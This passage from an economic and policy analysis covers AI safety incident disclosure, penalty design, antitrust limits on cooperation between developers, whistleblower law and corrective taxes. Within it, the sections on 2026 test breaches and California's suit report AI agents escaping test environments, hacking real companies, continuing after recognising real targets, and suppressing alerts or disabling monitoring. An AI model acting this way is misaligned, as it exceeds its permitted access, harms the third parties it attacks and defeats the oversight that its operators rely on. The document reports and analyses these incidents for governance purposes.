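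A shared loss of public trust can make warning worthwhile even without a lasting relationship. Suppose that warning B would cost A $3 million, but silence would lead to an accident at B that scares customers away from AI in general and costs A $4 million. A would rather warn B. But if A would also win $2 million of business from B's unhappy customers, silence would cost it only $2 million overall, so it would keep quiet. Developers therefore have more reason to warn about failures that the public would blame on the whole industry than about those it would blame on one company.

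### The 2026 test breaches

In 2026, models from several developers broke into real companies during tests involving Irregular, a cybersecurity firm. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A misconfiguration gave the test environment an internet connection it should not have had.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most precise dates. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts two days later, and by 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither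 had noticed the intrusion.

| Developer | Breach | How and when it learned | When it went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, from April | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | One website, date not given | Not given | 4 August |
| Meta | One company, date not given | From Irregular, probably in late July | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies, in May | From Irregular, in late July | 18 September |

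The OpenAI entry is separate from the Hugging Face attack (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Meta disclosed its breach on the same day that the news site The Information reported it. In *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, Griffin and Metz quote Meta as saying, without giving a date, that it heard of the breach from Irregular. The "late July" in Meta's row is inferred from Irregular's statement that it notified all relevant developers then (The Tribune, *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*).

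Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew of the misconfiguration until its July review. If so, Irregular could not have warned anyone before about 27 July. It told its other clients within days of that date. It could have done this without revealing any client's secrets, because the others needed to know only that the test machines had live internet access and that they should check their transcripts.

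An earlier discovery might have prevented some of the later breaches. Irregular says that Google's case involved the same problem as the other developers' cases, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the April breach within days, Irregular might have closed the connection before Google's tests in May. That is an inference, but Anthropic concedes that both companies could have checked internet access in advance and reviewed logs more thoroughly. Irregular would also have had a reason to hesitate before warning its clients, because the warning would have told all of them about a fault in its own product. No public evidence shows that it hesitated, though the claim that it did not know about the breach rests on Anthropic's account.

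The payoff table therefore does not explain why the misconfiguration lasted for months, though it fits what happened after July somewhat better. Google said nothing publicly for at least 49 days, until The Wall Street Journal asked. It told the affected companies and federal authorities, but argued that public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it recognised a real system. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* quotes Jack Cable, the head of a security start-up, who objected that the models were "doing actual cyberattacks".

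Irregular had already told the other developers about the misconfiguration, so Google's silence probably did not leave them exposed to it. But the developers missed a chance to compare how their models behaved. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while Mythos 5 noticed signs of the real internet but concluded anyway that it was still in a simulation. If Gemini did stop every time, other developers would want to know what in its training made the difference. Google did not volunteer even this fairly flattering account, which suggests that it expected any news of hacking to harm it.

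Anthropic took less time to go public, but it had the advantage of going second. OpenAI had already faced the initial public shock, and Anthropic could point out that its models had used an open connection rather than exploiting an unknown flaw to escape. An early disclosure can make later ones easier. It also serves as a warning, since OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to investigate.

### Channels that already exist

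In 2023, the companies committed to the White House that they would share safety information with one another and with governments, such as findings about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Wang and colleagues found that the six companies with the highest overall scores were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Membership may have directly raised their scores, because one indicator was whether a company had a forum or mechanism for sharing information.

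In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Because these exchanges are private, outsiders can't tell how often members warn one another or how serious the warnings are. Anthropic's account of the test breaches does not mention the Forum.

Developers can also test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. A rival knows where to look for problems and has little reason to understate them. But these models were already on sale, so the results could not affect the decision to release them.

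Governments can relay safety warnings between developers if they hear from several of them. In August 2026 the White House invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to discuss a voluntary framework for cybersecurity testing, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. An agency that saw all their results could spot a common flaw, but other developers would benefit only if the agency told them about it.

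Anyone can read public reports, including companies outside the Forum. Yeni Şafak reports that in September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting incidents, along with six previously undisclosed examples of misaligned behaviour. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public incident monitor, which covers the Anthropic breaches in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Such a monitor cannot list a breach until someone makes it public, and Google's was not public until mid-September.

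### When antitrust law gets in the way

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to fix prices or limit production, but a purely technical warning rarely creates legal risk. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice, which enforce antitrust law, stated that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats that statement as a useful model for sharing incident reports and information about AI vulnerabilities, but not for discussions about release dates, capabilities or the pace of development.

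By that standard, a developer can tell a rival that its test machines may be online, but it takes a real legal risk if it adds that it will delay its next model until March and asks the rival to do the same. A good motive may not protect it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites that case as a reason to doubt that agencies may accept less competition in exchange for other benefits.

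The distinction between cooperating on safety and agreeing to slow down explains much of a disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic had proposed a limited antitrust waiver, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies did not need one for their safety talks. Those talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety and not a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace across the industry, which is much harder to arrange under current law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing safe harbours offer only partial protection.

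Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also suspicious. He said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from competitors. Justice Department antitrust head Stanley Woodward promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. But as Mondaq points out, such guidance governs only the agency's own enforcement. Private plaintiffs and states could still sue, so a cautious company lawyer has some reason to worry even about a reasonable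 plan.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill by Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would set different rules for sharing warnings and for delaying models. Companies could exchange information about serious AI security risks, such as weapons development or loss of control, if they did so in good faith and almost entirely for that purpose. They could also agree to delay a model, but only after giving the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. Companies could not use information-sharing as a cover for price-fixing, dividing up markets or exchanging cost data. They would have to prove that they qualified, and the government could still ask a court to stop an arrangement likely to increase the overall risk.

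That is a reasonable division, with one drawback for outside oversight. The department would have to keep the notices secret, so the public might not learn that rivals had agreed to hold back a model, or why.

Google supported the bill in a July release from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), saying that it would give the industry "clear rules of the road". But Google could have announced its own breaches without new rules, because a company can describe what its model did without making an agreement with a rival. Google did not blame antitrust law for its silence, and any developer that does so in a similar case will be making an excuse.

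### What aviation has that AI lacks

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports of near misses and errors to the space agency NASA, which removes identifying details and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system but does not run it. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

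AI lacks several of the conditions that make incident reporting work in aviation. There are so many pilots that removing a name from a report usually hides who wrote it. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of the model or the test may be enough to identify the company. The FAA can also encourage pilots to report by offering to waive penalties, because it has the power to take away their licences. No federal agency licenses American AI developers, so none has a comparable penalty to waive. An airline reveals little by reporting a confusing chart, while a developer that explains why its model misbehaved may have to describe how it trained the model.

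NASA's independence would be easier to copy. A body with no power to punish developers and no products to sell them could collect reports of near misses, such as a model that reached the internet during a test but attacked nobody. Actual break-ins are more like accidents, which in aviation must be reported to separate investigators.

Developers could contractually require an evaluator with several clients to tell all of them about a flaw in a shared test environment within a few days of learning about it, without saying which client found it. The evaluator Irregular says it did roughly this in July. The requirement would help most when the evaluator finds its own mistake before any client does.

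## When do penalties make honest reporting the better choice?

Governments that want AI developers to report their own failures need a penalty they can threaten or waive, as aviation regulators have for pilots. The penalty has to matter to companies that earn billions of dollars a year.

### How large a penalty has to be

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a choice that depends on what the lawbreaker expects to gain and lose. By the same reasoning, a developer does better to report a problem if

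p × F > g

where p is the chance that someone discovers and proves its silence, F is the penalty, and g is what it gains by staying silent. The left side is the expected penalty. Suppose that reporting a flaw would delay a release and cost the developer $20 million. If silence has a 20% chance of coming to light, the penalty has to exceed $100 million. If the chance is 2%, it has to exceed $1 billion.

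A 20% chance of losing $100 million and a 2% chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected cost. The second costs the government less because it needs fewer inspectors, so rare but very large fines are the better policy in Becker's model. In practice, a judge may refuse to impose a ruinous fine for a late report, and executives may ignore a 2% risk.

The condition above also leaves something out. A report can reveal an incident that is itself punishable. Let H be the penalty for the incident, F the extra penalty for hiding it, and c the other costs of reporting, such as delay. A developer that reports loses c + H, and one that stays silent loses p × (H + F) on average. Reporting pays if

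p × F > c + (1 − p) × H

If reporting an incident costs a developer $2 million (c), the penalty for the incident is $10 million (H), and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered (p), the extra penalty for hiding has to exceed $50 million to make reporting the better choice. If the government halves H for companies that report, the extra penalty only has to exceed $25 million. If it doesn't punish reported incidents at all, any extra penalty is enough, because hiding already costs $2 million on average, the same as reporting. A government that raises penalties for incidents without also raising the extra penalty for hiding them gives developers more reason to hide.

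Some courts can order a company to give up the profits from its misconduct, a remedy called disgorgement. Disgorgement alone cannot deter silence unless discovery is certain, because a developer that loses its gain 20% of the time still keeps 80% of it on average.

### What the statutes threaten

Leading developers usually state their revenue as an annual run rate, an unaudited figure that scales recent sales up to a full year. The table uses a made-up run rate of $36.5 billion because it equals $100 million a day. It also uses an assumed 20% chance of detection and the largest fine the law allows.

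| Law | Maximum fine | Expected penalty | Time the developer needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $200,000 | 3 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $200,000 | 3 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $600,000 | 9 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $219 million | 2.2 days |
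| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | $500 | Under half a second |

California's SB 53 fines developers that fail to publish required documents, make false statements about catastrophic risk, fail to report a critical safety incident or break their own safety frameworks. If reporting an incident would delay a launch by one day and cost the developer $10 million in profit, a single $1 million fine would not make reporting worthwhile, even if detection were certain. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same weakness, although it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

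For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When the 3% cap applies, the maximum fine grows with the company, so a 20% chance of detection makes the expected penalty about 2.2 days of revenue at most. The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so if the developer's revenue has doubled since then, the expected penalty falls to 1.1 days of current revenue. The European Commission may also choose a fine much smaller than the maximum.

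Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the total penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on advertising, for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The court accepted a count of roughly 240,000 violations, each penalized at $1,250. A developer that made one misleading statement to a million customers could face a far larger penalty than one that hid a single dangerous incident from a regulator.

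### Sanctions other than fines

A court order to stop selling a model can cost more than any of the American fines. If the order lasts ten days, the developer in the table loses $1 billion in revenue. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is $200 million, a thousand times the expected penalty for one violation of SB 53. The actual loss would be smaller, because not all of that revenue is profit and some customers will wait until sales resume, but it would still exceed the expected penalty. An order also harms customers who depend on the model, so a court may hesitate to issue one.

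Personal penalties work differently because the people who decide what to report may not bear the company's losses. An executive who expects a $5 million bonus if a model ships on time may care more about the bonus than about a fine on the company. A 20% chance of personally losing $30 million would outweigh the bonus, provided the company did not pay on the executive's behalf. In its suit over ChatGPT, the Florida Attorney General's Office wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. It is also seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). However, personal liability may make executives less willing to put anything in writing.

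Threats of any size stop working when the company can't pay. Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A company with assets of W cannot lose more than W, so the condition becomes

p × min(F, W) > g

where min(F, W) is the smaller of the two. If a start-up has $50 million and a 20% chance of getting caught, even a $1 billion fine has an expected cost of only $10 million. The start-up will stay silent if that gains it more than $10 million.

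A leading developer could pay every fine in the table, so limits on what it can pay matter mainly for damages. A catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth, and the part it cannot pay has no effect on its decisions. A company can also limit what it would have to pay by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets. Governments can partly address this by fining companies for concealment before any harm occurs, while they can still pay. They can also require companies to hold assets or insurance.

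### Why silence often goes undetected

Nobody has measured how often AI developers get caught hiding safety information, so the 20% used above is an assumption. It would be right if a regulator heard about half of all hidden incidents, recognised 80% of those as violations, and could prove half of the violations it recognised.

Regulators seldom find incidents themselves. Services Australia seems to have learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI's email, and Google publicly confirmed its test breaches only after a newspaper asked. The developer may not know about an incident either. The California Attorney General's Office writes in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days after it happened. A penalty for hiding incidents cannot make a company report one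 it has not noticed. Catching those incidents requires a separate duty to monitor, with its own penalty.

Recognising a violation takes expertise that most agencies lack. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, while developers are best placed to invent safety practices. They recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, and add specific rules as knowledge improves. They concede that principles take more resources to enforce. A regulator that accuses a developer of having an unsafe model has to win a technical argument against the people who built it.

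Reporting duties are good candidates for specific rules from the start. To prove that a company missed a 15-day deadline, a regulator needs only the dates on which the company learned of the incident and reported it. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could already take the form of rules.

Regulators could also make developers prove that a model is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. If the regulator can block a release, a developer that leaves out a necessary test result may not get approval, so the regulator no longer has to detect the omission.

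The developer writes the safety case, and a regulator without expertise may accept a bad one. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a goal that the system have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Few officials could judge whether tests support a number that small. Buhl and colleagues list limited capacity to review safety cases as one of the main obstacles, and they report criticism from other industries that safety cases can give false assurance.

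### Borrowed expertise and capture

An agency that lacks expertise usually gets it from the industry. It hires former developers, asks current ones to explain their tests and adopts their standards. This can help it recognise violations, but it can also lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

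An agency can be captured without bribery, because its officials, like evaluators, may hope for a job at a developer or may have heard only the developer's side. In the deterrence condition, capture lowers p if the agency looks less carefully, and it lowers F if the agency settles for a small fine.

California has a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a report that AI-related companies brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, which counts against a simple version of the theory that regulators are captured by the industries they oversee. But the suit followed an attack that had been in the news for months, and an elected attorney general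 has reasons to act on a well-known case. Capture is more likely in routine decisions that nobody reports on, such as whether to question a vague summary of a risk assessment.

Having several enforcers helps if they make independent decisions. If three such agencies each have a 10% chance of catching a violation, there is a 27% chance that at least one will catch it. After the attack on Hugging Face, 15 states joined a coalition demanding transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In an August 2026 multistate letter, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) objected that OpenAI had never confirmed that its test environment was in fact isolated. The states all still depend on what OpenAI tells them, so their chances of discovering something it hides are not independent.

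Private watchdogs can find some violations by reading public documents. In February 2026, one claimed that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new*, 2026). Outsiders can compare a published framework with a published safety report in this way, but they cannot see a test result that appears in neither.

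### What employees can add

Employees who know about a hidden problem can make detection much more likely. Suppose 20 employees know, and the authorities have a 20% chance of discovering the problem without them. If each employee independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the overall chance of detection rises to 47%. The penalty needed to outweigh a $20 million gain from silence then falls from $100 million to about $43 million.

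The company can reduce this risk by frightening its staff or by telling fewer of them. The overall chance of detection drops to 28% if each person's chance of reporting falls to 0.5%, or if only five people know and each still has a 2% chance of reporting. Telling fewer people also makes the problem harder to fix, which hurts the company as well as the public.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with power over the matter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

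The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. Neither law clearly protects an employee who tells an outside evaluator such as METR. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

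None of these laws pays whistleblowers, and a career in a small industry can be worth more than a court will award. The US financial markets regulator gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases where sanctions exceed $1 million. Copying that rule into SB 53 would achieve little, because a single fine is capped at $1 million and so would not exceed the threshold. Even if it did qualify, the largest award would be $300,000, which would only offset a 30% chance of losing a job worth $1 million, and only if the fine were certain. Larger rewards might attract mistaken or malicious reports, which a small agency would have to sort through.

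### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 118 days after the company announced the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance, and neither rests directly on SB 53. California argues that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and endangered them by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

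According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count as a loss of control even if it harmed no one.

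California obtained the number but says it received few of the details. In September, the attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and only general descriptions of selected incidents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up, and the attorney general has publicly asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

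OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he lists the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also says OpenAI has cooperated constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. No court has yet ruled on either side's account.

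OpenAI has a point about being singled out. Anthropic, Google and Meta also had models that broke into other companies, though the attack on Hugging Face was larger and involved hundreds of agents working together. If California sues only the developer that has disclosed the most, others may decide to disclose less. California's case draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. In the extended condition, those disclosures increased the chance that OpenAI would have to pay H.

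The claim about withheld information, by contrast, would give other developers more reason to report if the court penalises OpenAI for hiding incidents or misleading the public, and gives it credit for what it volunteered. A penalty that depends only on the number of incidents would give them less reason to report.

California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations and applied the maximum to both named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, together they would owe $400,000. The developer in the table earns that in about six minutes. The total could be far higher if the court counted every person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants court orders changing how the company tests its models. Those orders probably matter more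 to OpenAI than the fine, because they could slow the development of every later model.

### Silence that breaks no rule

Penalties for failing to report have no effect if the law doesn't require a report. OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. If SB 53's 15-day limit had applied from the date of the write-up, the deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before the email.

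But SB 53 probably did not cover the breach. Most of its categories of critical safety incident involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. Another covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reports under SB 53 also go to California's emergency services office, which has no general duty to pass them to a foreign victim. Australia would therefore not have learned of the breach sooner if the fine under SB 53 had been larger. The breach may still cost OpenAI money, since California cites it in the suit.

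Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by requiring developers to provide documents and information. A developer that ignores a formal request, or gives incomplete or misleading information, risks the same 3% fine as one that breaks the main safety rules. The Commission can prove a refusal without proving that the model is dangerous. But it still has to know enough to ask the right question, and it may not notice when an answer is incomplete.

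NPR describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI cited when it announced its embedded evaluators, as nonbinding, so the legal penalty for breaking it is zero in the deterrence condition, whatever the chance of detection. Companies that break it may still lose public trust or the goodwill of an administration that buys their products and can restrict them. A public promise can also have legal consequences if it turns out to be misleading. California argues that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls that it did not have. But companies can guard against such claims by promising less, as some already seem to do in their safety frameworks.

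### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one.

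In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called this ambiguity "null compliance".

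The fines add up because each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could owe as much as $546,500. A fine that large could persuade many employers to pay for an audit if they expected to get caught.

The city's enforcement gave companies little reason to expect a penalty. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city department enforcing the law had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in two years. Applicants rarely know that an algorithm rejected them, so a system based on complaints will miss most violations. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of the violations in the companies it reviewed.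 At that rate, a fine would have to be about 17 times the gain from breaking the law to offset that gain.

SB 53 avoids some of these problems because it applies to a handful of large developers that the authorities can identify and that cannot easily claim to be exempt. But those developers still judge for themselves whether an event was a critical safety incident, much as New York employers judge whether their tools are covered. An agency could learn how often a developer's judgment was wrong by checking a random sample of the events it had decided not to report.

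### Can weak regulation be worse than none?

Regulation can reduce safety if it lets one company rely on another to do the safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies, a generalist that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use such as medicine. The generalist invests in safety first, and the specialist then adds more. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

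In the simplest version, each unit of final safety brings in one unit of revenue, and a company that adds x units of safety pays x². If the two companies split revenue equally and face no regulation, the generalist raises safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Each makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose the government requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. The generalist can then invest nothing, because the specialist will have to do all the work to stay in business. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to about 0.005, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 leads the generalist to stop investing, and safety falls further with a lower standard in that range. A standard of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter, while a standard below 0.375 would have no effect.

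Laufer and colleagues prove that such a standard exists whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which companies invest in both performance and safety, and found the same effect in some.

The result depends on which company the government regulates. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both gain because each can count on the other to invest. Companies that ask for regulation may therefore want a commitment they cannot make on their own, so a request for rules is not by itself evidence of regulatory capture.

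Laufer and colleagues use "weak" to mean a low standard and assume strict penalties for breaking it, so their model does not show that small fines or poor enforcement make people less safe. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety, which they have little reason to do when the harm falls on bystanders. If the generalist earned nothing from safety, it would invest nothing in it even without regulation, so a standard for the specialist could not reduce the generalist's investment.

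This argument gives little reason to expect SB 53 and the RAISE Act to backfire, because both apply to the companies that build AI models. It is a better objection to laws that regulate only the businesses that use AI. New York City's law is one of these, since it requires employers, not the firms that sell hiring tools, to arrange the audit. But it requires employers to publish the results without setting a limit on bias, so it lacks the kind of standard used in the theoretical model.

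A poorly enforced law could still do harm that the model leaves out. Customers might assume that a regulated product is safe, or legislators might consider the problem solved and reject a stronger bill. Wright and colleagues' counts can't show whether either happened in New York, but because they found that few employers published anything, false confidence in the published audits is a smaller danger than it would be if most had complied.

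## How must a corrective tax change when developers set their own prices?

A developer can report every incident on time and still leave other people to bear the harm. A corrective tax charges the developer for that harm, which gives it a reason to consider the harm when deciding what to sell. The idea comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, and the usual rule is to set the tax equal to the harm. Liability has the same effect if courts make a company pay for all the harm it does, so the arithmetic below applies to both.

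The rule that a corrective tax should equal the harm is meant for sellers that can't set their own prices. A seller with market power already keeps its price high and its sales low, so such a tax may cut sales too far. How much this matters for AI depends on how much market power frontier developers have.

### How much market power do frontier developers have?

Training a leading model has a large upfront cost, but answering each additional request costs little, so the company with the most customers can spread its training cost most widely. The same model can also serve many industries. Vipra and Korinek (2024), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, therefore expected a few companies to dominate the frontier, with intense competition just behind them. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative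 AI.

That lead did not keep rivals out. Anthropic was so small in 2023 that those figures list it under "others". Its revenue was $41 million that year and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), which covers the document Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. But few companies could do the same. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) counts $630 billion of computing contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel.

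The prospectus also gives a rough idea of Anthropic's margins. In the last quarter of 2025, the company took in about 67 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, which left 52% of revenue. Neither figure separates computing for training models from computing for serving customers. If much of the $5.6 billion went on training, Anthropic's margin over the cost of one more request was wider than 52%, though other costs of serving customers would narrow it. Before the prospectus was public, PitchBook (2026) estimated that about 44% of revenue was left after the direct costs of supplying the service.

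Margins used to be narrower. When Vipra and Korinek wrote, OpenAI charged $0.03 for 1,000 tokens from GPT-4, probably close to the cost of producing them. Costs have since fallen relative to revenue. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs were 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. A developer can therefore gain market power while cutting its prices, if its costs fall faster.

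A developer can also have market power while making large losses. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to reported accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A developer can charge far more than the cost of serving one more request and still lose money because it spends so much on training. It has to charge more than that cost to recover any of its training spending.

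There is also evidence that customers can resist higher prices. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing by the company's own standards. He blames a cool reception for several Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If customers switch that readily, a developer can't raise its prices far. Five customers also provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and buyers that large can bargain. Free downloadable models also limit prices, because a developer can't charge more than its lead over them is worth to the customer. That lead may be worth a lot for difficult programming but almost nothing for summarising emails.

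A wide margin may also reflect scarcity. If a developer has no spare computing capacity, a high price rations what it has, and the developer isn't withholding any. The direct test of market power would measure how many customers a developer loses when it raises its price by 10%, but company accounts don't contain that figure. The evidence fits a handful of developers with real but insecure market power better than it fits either a monopoly or a market of price takers. Still, the change in the tax rule is easiest to see in the monopoly case.

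### The rule for price takers

Suppose customers buy Q units of an AI service when the price is P = 100 − Q. A unit might be a million requests. Each unit costs 20 to supply and causes 30 in harm to people who are not customers, so it is worth supplying only if a customer values it at 50 or more. The best quantity is 50, because customers value the fiftieth unit at exactly 50.

Price-taking firms compete until the price falls to their own cost. Without a tax, that cost is 20, so they sell 80 units, 30 too many. If c is the supply cost, t the tax and h the harm, all per unit, competition leads to

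P = c + t

while the best outcome for society requires

P = c + h

The two agree when t = h. A tax of 30 raises the price to 50, and customers buy 50 units.

### The discount for a monopolist

A monopolist has to lower its price to sell more, and the lower price applies to everything it sells. If it sells 50 units, for example, selling one more lowers the price of each of them by 1. The monopolist gains 50 from the extra unit but loses 50 on the others.

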